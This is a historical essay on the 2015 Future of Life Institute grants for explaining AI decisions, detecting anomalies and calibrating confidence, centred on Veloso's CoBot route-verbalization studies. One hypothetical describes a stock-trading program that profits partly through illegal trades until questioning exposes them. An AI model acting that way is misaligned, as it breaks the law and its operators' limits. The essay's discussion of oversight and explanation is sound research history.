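# Early explanation and transparency projects for complex AI systems, 2015–2017

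## Background: the 2015 grants and the problems they set out to solve

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, announced grants to 37 research teams for work on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) "robust and beneficial". Most of the teams studied topics unrelated to explanation, such as the economics of automation, the control of autonomous weapons, or ways for a machine to learn what people prefer. But a few set out to make AI systems explain their own actions, signal when they were likely to be wrong, or recognise situations that their designers had not foreseen. Their work fell mostly between 2015 and 2017, shortly before researchers began the systematic attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks that is now called mechanistic interpretability.

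### The grant round

The 2015 grants grew out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in early January of that year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) records that the organisers brought together AI researchers from universities and companies with economists, lawyers and ethicists, and kept the press out so that people would speak freely. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, spoke in a session on whether machine intelligence might one day improve itself explosively. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, sat on a panel about law and ethics and later won one of the grants.

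An open letter and a list of research priorities accompanied the meeting, and the letter collected over 8,000 signatures. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) divided near-term computer science research into verification (proving that a system meets a formal specification), validity (ensuring that a system that meets its specification does no harm), security against manipulation, and control (people's ability to correct a system after it has started to operate). Explanation has no heading of its own, but it bears on control, since a person who cannot tell why a robot did something will struggle to correct it. Detecting unforeseen situations belongs under validity. As Russell and colleagues point out, a proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the behaviour satisfies certain requirements",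 so it offers no protection when the assumptions are false.

Musk pledged $10 million for such research within days of the conference. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which he advised, reported on 15 January that most of the money would go to technical work (CSER, 2015). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then issued a call for proposals, which it reproduces in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The call offered roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for projects of up to three years, subject to confidential review by experts. FLI wanted research that conventional funders would probably pass over, and gave priority to work that would still matter if AI greatly exceeded its abilities at the time. Near-term problems qualified if their solutions looked like first steps towards long-term ones, so the programme could include work on office robots and image classifiers.

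Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000 after its staff read the first-round applications and concluded that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published two totals for the round. In its launch notice, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, FLI planned to award about $7 million to the 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, but its programme page gives the figure as $6.5 million. The larger total matches the money available, which was up to $6 million from Musk plus Open Philanthropy's contribution. The smaller may reflect what FLI eventually paid out. The $11 million in the notice's title includes a further $4 million of Musk's pledge that FLI held back for later work.

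Open Philanthropy's staff thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere, so a paper that acknowledges FLI funding might have been written without it. They also found deep learning, already one of the leading topics in AI, somewhat under-represented among the winners. They suspected that the application process was partly responsible, because FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy considered transparency and the calibration of uncertainty (how well a system's stated confidence matches its actual rate of success) among the most promising directions, though it held that view "with low confidence".

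### Five grants

Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, received $200,000 for the project closest to explanation in the everyday sense. In the summary printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Explanations for Complex AI Systems*, she proposed robots that people could question about their recommendations and actions, and then correct. The robots would draw their answers from logs of what they had sensed and done. Her test machines were the CoBots, mobile service robots that her group already operated. In Fortune, Vanian (2015), *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, gave the example of a stock-trading program that makes excellent returns, partly through illegal trades. A person discovers the illegal trades by asking the program why it trades as it does. This example assumes that the program's answer would be faithful, meaning that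 it would report what actually produced the trades, but a fluent answer may not be faithful.

Fuxin Li's grant was the smallest of the five, at $121,642, and the only one of the three central grants aimed specifically at deep networks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) awarded it to him at the Georgia Institute of Technology, but he carried out the work at Oregon State. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) lists Oregon State as the authors' affiliation and acknowledges FLI's funding. According to FLI's *Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong*, Li wanted to find out why the training of deep networks succeeds when it does, and to estimate how far to trust each prediction on new data. For the estimate, he proposed measuring how far a new image lies from the region, within the space of all possible images, where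 the network works well. A robot could use the result to refrain from a dangerous manoeuvre when its vision was unreliable.

Dietterich received $200,000 from the Future of Life Institute for an Oregon State project titled *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation*. He was concerned with systems that encounter something entirely missing from their model of the world. He proposed to give each input an anomaly score, measuring how unusual it is compared with the data seen so far, and to build these scores into existing prediction methods. One of these methods was conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen frequency, provided that new data resemble the old. The scores were meant to help when new data differ from the old. The project also covered systems that plan sequences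 of actions. These systems were to rule out unsafe outcomes before pursuing their goals, and to ask people for help when necessary.

Two further grants started with other problems and later moved toward explanation and transparency. Percy Liang of Stanford University received $255,160 to develop learning methods that tolerate changed conditions, and tests that run while a system is in use, detect when its assumptions no longer hold, and trigger a reasonable fallback (Future of Life Institute, *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*). By the summer of 2016 he was presenting two papers at a workshop on human interpretability in machine learning. Daniel Weld of the University of Washington received $200,000 for a proposal to give planning software social norms that it would not knowingly violate (Future of Life Institute, *Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning*, 2023).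 His abstract does not mention explanation, but his group later studied classifiers' blind spots.

The three central grants total $521,642, or seven to eight per cent of the round, and all five total a little under $1 million. For comparison, FLI recommended $1.5 million for a single policy research centre under Nick Bostrom at Oxford.

### Classifiers, networks and confidence

Much of the work concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed list of categories. A classifier might label a photograph "cat" or "lorry", or a film review "favourable" or "unfavourable". Engineers collect examples with known answers, called training data, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its outputs fit those answers, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The engineers then measure the classifier's accuracy on test data, which are examples they kept out of training.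 This accuracy indicates how the classifier will perform in use only if the inputs it receives there come from the same source as the test data. A blacked-out sensor or a change in what users want is enough to break that assumption. Liang stressed that the resulting failures are often silent, because the system keeps producing answers as before.

A deep network has many layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple function, often one that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting numbers, called activations, are the next layer's input. Training adjusts the weights. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images in 2015, slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. A filter may cover only 3 by 3 pixels, and its output is a kind of new image with high values wherever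 the filter's pattern occurs. This design suits pictures because neighbouring pixels tend to be related.

The last layer of a classifying network produces one raw score *f* for each category, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into percentages. The share of category *i* is

*pᵢ* = exp(*fᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*fⱼ*),

and researchers usually call the largest share the network's confidence. Suppose that three categories have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. The shares are then about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same shares, because only the differences between scores matter. Confidence in this sense measures how far the leading category is ahead of its rivals. It does not measure whether the input looks like any of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, working outside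 the FLI round, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average confidence of 91 per cent.

The digit classifier also illustrates Dietterich's terms. When it divides its confidence between a 4 and a 9, the uncertainty is a known unknown, because the model can represent it. The possibility that the image shows no digit at all is an unknown unknown. The model cannot represent it, because its confidence across the ten digits must add up to 100 per cent whatever the image contains. In Dietterich's history of the field, early AI dealt with chess and other closed worlds in which everything was known, researchers from the 1980s on used probability to handle known unknowns, and unknown unknowns remained to be addressed.

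### How to judge a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector, a program that warns of errors or abnormal inputs. If one input in a hundred is abnormal, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99 per cent of the time but useless. Researchers therefore report both the detection rate, which is the share of abnormal inputs that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of normal inputs that do. Most detectors output a score, and the user picks the threshold above which the alarm sounds. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other.

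The AUC, or "area under the curve", summarises the trade-off between detection rate and false alarm rate over all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate, and the AUC equals the chance that a random abnormal input scores higher than a random normal one. For example, if three abnormal inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two normal ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the abnormal input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

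A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly in practice when abnormal inputs are rare, as Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledge. For example, if 10 of 1,000 inputs are abnormal, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent will raise 9 justified alarms and about 50 false ones. Anyone checking the alarms will spend most of their time on false ones.

### Why deep networks seemed opaque

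Older AI systems were easier to inspect. Veloso's abstract mentions automated theorem provers, whose conclusions come with the knowledge and rules that led to them. A deep network instead has a very large number of weights tuned by an algorithm, and a single layer may output thousands of unlabeled activations. In 2015 even the people who built such networks worked largely by trial and error. Li wrote in his proposal that "very little is understood about those networks" and that good performance took months of manual tuning. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that a network misclassifies them, made this lack of understanding hard to ignore. The changes to an image could be too small for a person to notice, and an image made to fool one network would sometimes fool another. Li and Li observe that this led many people to ask whether the networks had learned the proper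 rules at all. High test accuracy could not settle the question, because the test images came from the same source as the training images.

### The evidence the projects left

There are several kinds of evidence on these projects. Proposals, progress reports and interviews document what the investigators intended and whom they had in mind. Veloso's group had a working robot that moved about a real building. Others ran laboratory experiments on image networks or compared anomaly detectors on common benchmarks, and some tested explanations on people. Part of the work on declining to answer consists of theorems, whose guarantees apply only where their assumptions hold. Other researchers later re-tested some of the methods. These re-tests matter most for the detectors, since the first tests of a detector usually cover only the failures its designers had thought of.

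## Proposals, progress reports and interviews: who was meant to read the explanations

All five investigators wrote a plain-language summary and a technical abstract for FLI, and FLI's writers later interviewed them. Dietterich and Li also sent progress reports after the first year. These texts show what the investigators intended, but they are poor evidence of results, because the investigators wrote the proposals before doing the work and were judging their own projects in the reports and interviews. FLI also added later interviews to pages it had first published in 2016, so a page's date may not apply to everything on it. For example, *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) is dated 30 September 2016 but includes an interview that mentions a conference paper from 2018.

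The investigators had two kinds of reader in mind, often without distinguishing between them. End users rely on a system's output or meet the system in daily life, like a visitor whom a robot guides through a building. They need an answer they can act on and enough understanding to trust the system as much as it deserves. Overseers, such as developers and auditors, are responsible for checking, correcting or stopping the system, and they need to find faults and fix them. A true explanation that satisfies an end user may still be of no use to an overseer.

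### A robot in a corridor

Veloso promised the most to both overseers and people who meet robots. *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso* (Kumar, 2016) reprints the proposal, in which she wanted robots to be transparent about their "representations, interpretations, choices, and decisions, in summary, their internal state". Few visitors care about a robot's internal state, so this reads as a promise to overseers. But she also wanted systems that were "accepted and trusted by humans", and in the interview she hoped to help "a random person who meets a robot" ask it questions.

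By 2016 the CoBots had travelled more than 1,000 kilometres through a university building, much of the time out of their developers' sight. The work began because those developers, Veloso's group, wanted to know how the trips had gone and how the robots had perceived their surroundings. The robots recorded numbers, such as distances to walls, motor speeds and map coordinates, which would mean nothing to a visitor. Veloso therefore planned a spoken or written account with adjustable detail. A developer might expect a long account that included battery levels, while a visitor might only want to know how long a trip between two offices takes.

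An explanation can have the right amount of detail for its reader and still be wrong. Suppose a CoBot takes the north corridor to an office although the south corridor is shorter, and a visitor asks why. The robot's map marks a door in the south corridor as locked, but the building's staff unlocked it for good a month ago. The visitor might be content with "The south corridor is closed, and this way takes two minutes." This answer is short and usable, and it is faithful to how the robot chose its route, because the map entry did produce that route. But the south corridor is open, and the answer gives the visitor more confidence in the robot just when it has made a mistake.

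A developer would need to know which routes the planning software compared, how it scored each one, which map entry ruled out the south corridor, and when somebody last checked that entry. More detail about the journey would not help her, because even a complete account of the north corridor, with every turn and battery reading, need not mention a door that the robot never passed. Veloso's abstract covers "choices" as well as actions, so her proposal left room for an account of the rejected route. At the time of the interview, however, her group was working on turning recorded routes into language, and Kumar wrote only that the robots would "hopefully" reveal the reasons for their decisions.

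The two roles also overlap in Veloso's project. Her developers were to question the robot in ordinary language, as a visitor would. She also wanted visitors to be able to correct the robot. If it reported which way it had come, a visitor could tell it to take the other way next time. That visitor would be doing part of an overseer's job without the information an overseer has. In the invented case, the instruction would correct this one route but leave the door marked as locked, so the robot would keep avoiding it on other errands.

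### Alarms and scores

Dietterich put both "transparent" and "explanation" in his project's title, but neither word appears in his summary or abstract, which are about acting safely amid unknown unknowns. A cautious system would ask people for help, but he did not describe what it would tell them. A person whom a self-driving car asks for help would presumably want to know what the car had flagged as unusual.

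The project's later documents have the same emphasis. In the first progress report, the team described its work on conformal prediction, anomaly detectors and benchmark data, and planned to spend the second year on detection as well. In *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, slides from a January 2017 workshop, Fern, Dietterich and colleagues (2017) set out two tasks: detecting objects of new kinds, and detecting unfamiliar situations while a system follows behaviour it learned from demonstrations. They wanted mathematical guarantees for this detection and did not list explanation among their goals. They invited collaborators to work on what a system should do after an alarm, and on how to prove that the detector and the response are safe together.

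In the interview, Dietterich suggested that a car which detects an anomaly might slow down and pull off the road. But he warned that stopping is not always safest, for instance on ice with other cars close behind. In these examples the alarm goes first to the car's control software, which needs a signal it can act on within moments rather than an explanation.

The "explanation" in Dietterich's title probably refers to research his group had already started. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015), which Dietterich co-authored, first appeared on 28 February 2015. FLI announced its grants more than four months later, so they cannot have paid for that version. The explanations are meant for an analyst, for example in a security office, who receives the most unusual cases from a detector and has to decide which are real threats. Most detectors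 gave no indication of why a case was unusual.

Fern presented this work at a colloquium in Berkeley in May 2016. In the slides, *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues distinguish threats that the detector never flags from threats that it flags but the analyst dismisses, perhaps because she has too much information and too little time. Their explanations were meant to reduce the analyst's errors. Each lists the features of a case in order of importance to the detector, so that she can look at the most telling evidence first.

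The analyst is both an end user and an overseer, because she relies on the detector's output and decides which of its alarms to act on. But she oversees the cases, not the detector itself. The explanations come only with cases the detector flags, so they may help her dismiss a harmless one quickly without revealing that the detector misses a whole class of attacks. A developer trying to improve the detector would have to start from the missed cases.

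Li also used the word "explanation", but he meant a scientific explanation for researchers. According to his abstract in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Fuxin Li*, he hoped to find an explanation of why and when the training of deep networks succeeds. He intended his confidence estimates for a robot's control software, and gave the example of a robot that mistakes a wall for an object, goes to fetch it and hits the wall. An overseer who went through the records afterwards could see when the network had been unreliable, but could not tell from the estimates alone whether the cause was poor light, an unfamiliar object or deliberate tampering.

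The interview with Li first appeared in February 2017 as the Future of Life Institute's *Making Deep Learning More Robust*. In it he said he aimed to make deep learning "increasingly self-aware", meaning that a network should recognise what type of data it has seen and what type it can handle. His progress report suggested that estimating this might help to avoid accidents like a Tesla crash of May 2016, in which, by his account, a brightly lit lorry had misled the car's system. He called the lorry an adversarial example, but "unusual input" would be a better description because nobody had designed it to fool the car. The team planned to test the idea but had not yet done so, so the Tesla example shows what Li hoped the method would be used for.

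### Liang and Weld on explanation

Liang's abstract, in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, is about whether a system has good reasons, not whether it can report them. He complained that learning algorithms often reproduce the right outputs without learning "the underlying reason for making certain predictions". Such a system may fail when conditions change, because the pattern it relied on may no longer hold.

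In the later interview, from the end of 2017 or later, Liang spoke more about the people affected. He asked what anyone should do with a system that is 80 per cent reliable, since a user can't tell from average accuracy which answers belong to the other 20 per cent. If someone asks how many painkillers to take, Liang would rather the system replied "I don't know" than made a dangerous guess. This reply protects the end user without explaining anything. Such replies would help an overseer mainly when many are collected, because a developer could see from the declined questions where the system needed more training data.

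Liang also considered people who never chose to use the system. A pedestrian crossing a road has some idea of what a human driver will do, but may have none of what a computer-driven car will do. The pedestrian needs to predict the car's behaviour, so an explanation after the event comes too late. For developers, Liang's group was tracing predictions back to the training examples behind them, and he hoped this would become a standard tool for diagnosing faults. The group expected the same research to give end users explanations of decisions that affected them. But a list of influential training examples is much more useful to someone who can inspect and change the training data than to a patient or a loan applicant.

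Weld's change of emphasis was the largest. In his original proposal, reprinted in *AI Researcher Daniel Weld* (Kumar, 2016), he observed that planning software has no understanding of harm and cannot tell good side effects from bad ones. By his interview on 27 September 2017, explanation had become his main subject. *Explainable AI* (Davey, 2017) reports that he considered understanding and trusting machines "the key problem to solve" in AI safety. Kumar's page on Weld, dated 1 October 2016, now includes the same interview directly below the old proposal, so a reader could easily conclude that FLI had funded a project on explanation from the start. The page lists only one publication for the grant, an opinion article from May 2016, so it does not show that FLI paid for Weld's later research on explanation.

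Weld came to explanation through the problem of unknown unknowns. His example was a classifier trained only on brown and black dogs that classifies a white dog as not a dog, with high confidence. Such a classifier will not flag the case for human help, so somebody or something else has to find the mistake. Once people have found it, Weld argued, they will want to know why the classifier made it and why it was so confident. These are questions an overseer would ask, and Weld described the purpose as finding, understanding and working towards correcting mistakes.

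He was also the most explicit of the five about the drawbacks of simplifying. He told Davey that every explanation leaves something out, and that deciding which simplifications are acceptable is a "tricky judgment question" because audiences want different levels of detail. Davey added that developers will prefer to see some concepts as graphics, whereas consumers will need ordinary language.

Weld's main example of a user was a doctor using diagnostic software that she did not train and whose workings she cannot understand. He wanted a second program to study the first, find its blind spots and discuss them with her. The doctor is an end user, but she also has to decide whether to overrule the software, so a reassuring summary would not be enough. If the software had been trained on too few patients of a certain age, for example, she would need to know that before treating a patient of that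 age.

In his proposal on ethical constraints, Weld suggested that a system should ask for a person's approval before it carries out an unusual plan, and that over time it could learn from the answers which actions are acceptable. That person would be acting as an overseer, and their approval would mean little if they could not understand the plan.

### The research priorities and the 2016 transparency workshop

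The research priorities that accompanied the 2015 open letter were mainly about the overseer. Russell and colleagues used the word "transparency" only in a passage on autonomous weapons, where they asked how to encourage transparency and public debate. They summed up the problem of control in a developer's question, "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" They also asked for research on when a system should hand control to a person and how to direct human judgement to the decisions that matter most. Dietterich's alarms and Li's confidence estimates fit this request well.

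The document gives less space to public acceptance. Russell and colleagues cite a 1994 paper in which Weld and a co-author argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. Acceptance there depends on safety, whereas Veloso expected explanations to contribute to both. Another grant in the round dealt with oversight but not explanation. In an abstract on the Future of Life Institute's programme page, the applicant proposed that a system should make the decisions a human operator would have made, without consulting the operator each time. The project would also have to help operators oversee matters too complex for them to reason about unaided, but the abstract does not describe how.

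Transparency became a topic of its own in May 2016, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the safety of advanced AI, and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute held a 22-day colloquium on robust and beneficial AI. They devoted the first of its four weeks to transparency, with a workshop on 28 and 29 May. On MIRI's page for the event, *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, the organisers explained that people often cannot understand an AI system's internal states and reasoning, which makes it harder to anticipate the system's behaviour and correct its errors. Transparency in this sense is meant for the people who oversee the system. The organisers listed Dietterich's FLI project under transparency but placed Weld's under preference specification, which suits his original proposal.

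According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), just over 50 people took part in the colloquium, about 15 of them on an average day, and the workshop on preferences excited participants more than the one on transparency. Some participants discussed how to train systems that produce explanations for overseers. Others considered borrowing from complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are to solve, which includes methods for a weak computer to check a claim made by a much stronger one. They hoped that people could check a powerful AI system's reasons in a similar way.

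Dietterich gave the overview talk at the workshop. His slides, Dietterich (2016), *Issues Concerning AI Transparency*, give four reasons for wanting transparency:

- Trust, especially in high-stakes systems such as surgical robots and power grids. This includes confidence that nobody has tampered with the system.
- Interaction between people and machines. People need to know what a system can do, when to rely on it and how it will behave.
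- Collaboration between machines, which need models of one another's knowledge, abilities, preferences and costs.
- Software engineering, where developers have to train a system, look for ways in which it might fail, and repair it.

Trust and interaction matter most to end users, though overseers need them too, and software engineering concerns developers. Explanations used for collaboration between machines have no human reader. The list is much broader than the abstract of Dietterich's grant, so the workshop is better evidence of what he understood by transparency than of what FLI had paid him to study.

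Dietterich also raised a doubt about explaining systems to end users, which he called the "explanation paradox". He wrote that in the 1980s, companies selling expert systems, programs that reasoned with rules written by specialists, found that customers insisted on an explanation feature and then never used it. People were willing to trust a system after very little experience with it. He suggested that they might overestimate how general its knowledge was, or assume that it worked from broad principles when it had memorised thousands of cases. The slides give no data or reference for this history. If it is right, users trust systems easily, and a useful explanation would sometimes have to reduce that trust.

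Dietterich spent the rest of the talk on seven open problems, several of them about what an overseer could do with an explanation. He asked how to make sure explanations are faithful to a system's mechanism, and whether a person could change one component and observe the result. In the corridor example, the developer would mark the door as open and see whether the robot changed its route. He noted that some behaviour may have no short description, in which case an account brief enough for a visitor would have to omit part of the cause. He also wanted ways to check that similar inputs produce similar outputs, build realistic tests without accidental clues that a system could exploit, and repair a fault without creating new ones. The remaining two problems were how to measure collaboration between machines and how to judge an explanation's quality.

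One of Dietterich's slides shows an end user with some of an overseer's power. The user edits an explanation, for instance by deleting a feature that should not have counted, and the classifier changes to match. Dietterich labelled both steps as approximations. The explanation only approximates what the classifier does, and the change to the classifier only approximates what the user meant. Veloso's plan to let visitors correct a robot in conversation would have the same problem.

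Dietterich listed several possible measures of an explanation's quality. One was user satisfaction, after which he put two question marks. The others were whether people take appropriate action, whether they learn when to trust the system, and whether they can predict what it will do and when it will ask for help. All of these require experiments with people, which he described as expensive, and he asked whether cheaper substitutes existed. Fern's slides from the same colloquium describe one substitute, a classifier that the group trained to stand in for real analysts because it could not run large experiments with them.

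## A robot that describes its own route: the system and its dialogue study

*Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017), a set of slides for a January 2017 workshop, lists questions people might ask a CoBot, including "Which path did you take?", "How long did it take to arrive here?" and "Why are you late?" Veloso's group had already published a system that could answer the first two. It turned a route through the building into English sentences, a process the group called verbalization, and listeners could choose how much to hear. The third question was harder because the system worked from the route and had no access to the reasons behind it.

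Two papers describe the system. *Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) sets out the method for turning a route into sentences. *Dynamic Generation and Refinement of Robot Verbalization* (Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2016) adds a way for people to ask, in their own words, for a different version. Kumar lists both as publications of Veloso's FLI grant, but the first acknowledges only the Department of Defense, while the second acknowledges FLI, the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and the Department of Defense. FLI therefore helped pay for the dialogue study, but it is unclear whether it helped fund the original algorithm.

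### From a route to sentences

The program needs a map and a route. The map consists of points joined by edges. A point *p* = (*x*, *y*, *b*, *z*) is a position on floor *z* of building *b*. An edge *e* = ⟨*p*₁, *p*₂, *d*, *t*⟩ joins two points and gives the distance *d* and travel time *t* between them. The researchers labelled points with room numbers and room types, such as office, kitchen or elevator, and listed the points that make up each corridor and bridge. A route has a start point, a finish point, the points in between where the robot turns, and the straight edges that connect them.

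The simplest possible account would read out the edges and turns in order, beginning, for example, "I went straight for 8.5 meters and turned left". This is accurate, but few visitors think of a building in metres. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore defined a "verbalization space" with three dimensions, each of which the listener can set separately:

- Abstraction is the vocabulary. Level 1 uses the robot's own map coordinates, Level 2 uses angles, distances and times, Level 3 uses left turns, right turns and straight stretches, and Level 4 uses landmarks such as rooms and corridors.
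- Locality is the part of the route to cover. It can be the whole route, one region (a building or a floor), or the surroundings of a single landmark.
- Specificity is the amount of detail. A "general picture" gives the start and finish, the total distance or the time taken. A "summary" gives the same information for each floor, and a "detailed narrative" describes every edge.

The program can describe any route at four levels of abstraction, three of locality and three of specificity. This gives 36 combinations, though some may produce the same description.

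The main example in the paper is a trip from office 3201 on the third floor to office 7416 on the seventh. Suppose that a researcher wants a detailed narrative of the whole route in terms of landmarks. The program first selects the Level 4 vocabulary and labels the points on the route with the landmarks that the map gives for them. It then cuts the route down to the part the listener asked about, which in this case is all of it. Next it merges neighbouring points that have the same label, leaving seven segments. For each segment it fills in a sentence template that the researchers wrote by hand:

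| Segment | Phrase |
|---|---|
| Office 3201 (start) | "I started from office 3201" |
| Corridor 3200 | "I went through the 3200 corridor" |
| Elevator | "I took the elevator and went to the seventh floor" |
| Bridge on floor 7 | "I took the 7th floor bridge" |
| Kitchen on floor 7 | "I passed the kitchen" |
| Corridor 7400 | "I went through the 7400 corridor" |
| Office 7416 (finish) | "I reached office 7416" |

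Finally, the program joins the phrases with "then".

Somebody who walked with the robot on the seventh floor might want to know only how far they went. They would choose Level 2 abstraction, the seventh-floor region and the general picture. The program then attaches distances and times to the edges instead of landmarks, discards everything on the third floor, and treats the remainder as one segment. The result is a single sentence: "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor." It shares almost no information with the long account of the same trip, which mentions the bridge and the kitchen but gives no distances or times.

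Some of the wording suggests more than the program's data supports. In "I passed the kitchen", the word "kitchen" comes from a label on the map, so the robot would produce the same phrase if the room had become a storeroom. The program also chooses at random between "visited" and "passed" in its template for rooms, to avoid repetition. A listener could easily conclude from "visited" that the robot had gone into the room.

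The past tense raises a similar problem. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the method can describe either a planned or a completed route, and they did not yet distinguish between the two. But their algorithm takes as input the planner's route, with expected or actual times, not a full log of the trip. If the robot departed from its plan and nobody updated the route, "I went through the 7400 corridor" could be false.

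To test the algorithm, the researchers generated 12 routes within a single floor and 12 across several floors, ran the program on each with all 36 settings, and counted the words and numbers in the resulting 864 accounts. Detailed narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words depending on the vocabulary, summaries 14 to 21, and general pictures 10 to 18. Summaries were barely longer than general pictures because half of the routes stayed on one floor, where the two are identical. The counts confirm that the settings change the text as intended, but the test did not involve people listening to the robot.

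### Asking for a different account

Perera and colleagues wanted people to make requests in ordinary language, since a visitor can't be expected to ask for "Level 4, global environment, detailed narrative". They also wanted people to be able to change their requests after hearing the answer. They therefore needed a program that could work out from a sentence which setting the speaker wanted.

The researchers collected examples through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each of 100 participants imagined that the robot had just arrived at their office and that they wanted to know how it had got there. One question was how they would get the robot to "thoroughly recount its path". After typing a request, they saw an example answer and wrote a second request for the opposite, such as a briefer version. Each person did this 12 times, which produced 2,400 requests.

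The researchers sorted the requests into six categories, one for the high end and one for the low end of each dimension. They labeled each request according to the survey question that had prompted it, rather than reading it and judging what its author wanted. This saved a great deal of work but introduced errors that no classifier could avoid. For example, the paper's sample request "How did you get here?" gives no clue to the desired vocabulary, location or level of detail.

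The researchers left the three dimensions out of the survey so that participants would choose their own words, but the questions still supplied some of the vocabulary. The question meant to elicit requests for the lowest level of abstraction included the phrase "in terms of what the robot computes". In the demonstration that Perera and colleagues later published, the user asks the robot to rephrase "in terms of what you computed". People who had not read the survey question might phrase this request quite differently, or not think to make it.

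The team compared two standard methods of classifying text. A naive Bayes classifier learns how often each word occurs in each category of request. For a new request containing the words *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, it chooses the category *c* with the largest value of

*P*(*c*) × *P*(*w*₁ | *c*) × *P*(*w*₂ | *c*) × …,

where *P*(*c*) is the share of training requests in that category and *P*(*w* | *c*) is the frequency of a word within it. If "exactly" is common in requests for detail and rare elsewhere, its presence will favour the detailed category. Logistic regression instead learns a weight for each word in each category and adds the weights up. Both methods ignore most of the grammar.

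Logistic regression was the most accurate, classifying 73.37 per cent of requests held out of training correctly. Naive Bayes reached 72.11 per cent with single words, but only 69 per cent with pairs of adjacent words, because most pairs occurred too rarely in the small collection. Guessing would have been right about one time in six, since the survey produced equal numbers of requests in all six categories. Accuracy rose as the researchers added participants, so more data would probably have helped.

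In the demonstration, a user asks the robot to tell "exactly" how it got there. The classifier picks the detailed narrative, and the robot lists offices and corridors with the time each took. The user then asks only about the open area, and the program narrows the locality. When the user asks the robot to rephrase its answer in terms of what it computed, the program switches to Level 1 and gives map coordinates. Each request changes one dimension, so the user does not have to repeat earlier preferences. However, the classifier distinguishes only the two ends of each dimension, so a user could not ask specifically for the middle levels, such as a summary of each floor.

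A further test involved seven people. The researchers explained the CoBot and the three dimensions to them, gave them an account of a route, and told them in which direction to change it. Each participant then phrased a request, received a new account, and reported whether it matched their expectations. With four routes per person and three requests per route, this came to 84 exchanges:

| | Matched | Almost matched | Did not match | Total |
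|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request classified correctly | 32 | 6 | 8 | 46 |
| Request classified incorrectly | 8 | 6 | 24 | 38 |

The classifier's accuracy was 54.76 per cent, well below its result on the survey data, even though these participants knew what the robot could vary. Perera and colleagues report an overall success rate of 64.28 per cent, which counts all 46 correctly classified requests plus eight misclassified ones whose answers still satisfied the participant. But the 46 include eight after which the participant was not satisfied. Participants judged that the new account matched their expectations in 40 of the 84 exchanges (48 per cent), or 62 per cent if near matches are counted.

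Perera and colleagues did not consider the errors a serious problem, because a user who gets the wrong kind of account can ask again. That is reasonable for a question about a trip between offices. But they did not measure how many attempts people needed, and a user might give up after getting the wrong kind of account twice.

### What the tests did not measure

Neither paper tested what listeners learned from the accounts. A participant could be satisfied with a description and still not know what the robot would do next or whether something had gone wrong. Nobody compared the accounts with an independent record of the trips. Rosenthal and colleagues cited earlier studies in which explanations had increased people's trust in software and improved their understanding of it. They considered the need for such accounts well documented, so they tested only whether their program could vary its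 output.

The same group did test people's understanding of a robot in 2016, but with lights instead of sentences. Baraka, Rosenthal and Veloso (2016), in *Enhancing Human Understanding of a Mobile Robot's State and Actions using Expressive Lights*, fitted a CoBot with a strip of coloured lights. A green bar grew as the robot progressed through a task, a fast red flash meant something was blocking its path, and a slow blue pulse meant it was waiting for help. The Department of Defense paid for this study, and the paper does not mention FLI.

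Forty-two people watched nine videos of the robot online. Half of the viewers saw it with its lights on and half with its lights off. The videos contained no speech and no readable screen. After each one, viewers chose which of four options best explained what the robot was doing or why. In one video, for example, the robot steers around a person and then stops in front of a plant, which it has registered as an obstacle. Viewers who saw the lights were right 75.66 per cent of the time, compared with 56.08 per cent for the others. They also reported a larger increase in trust in robots, although the two groups ended up trusting the CoBot about equally.

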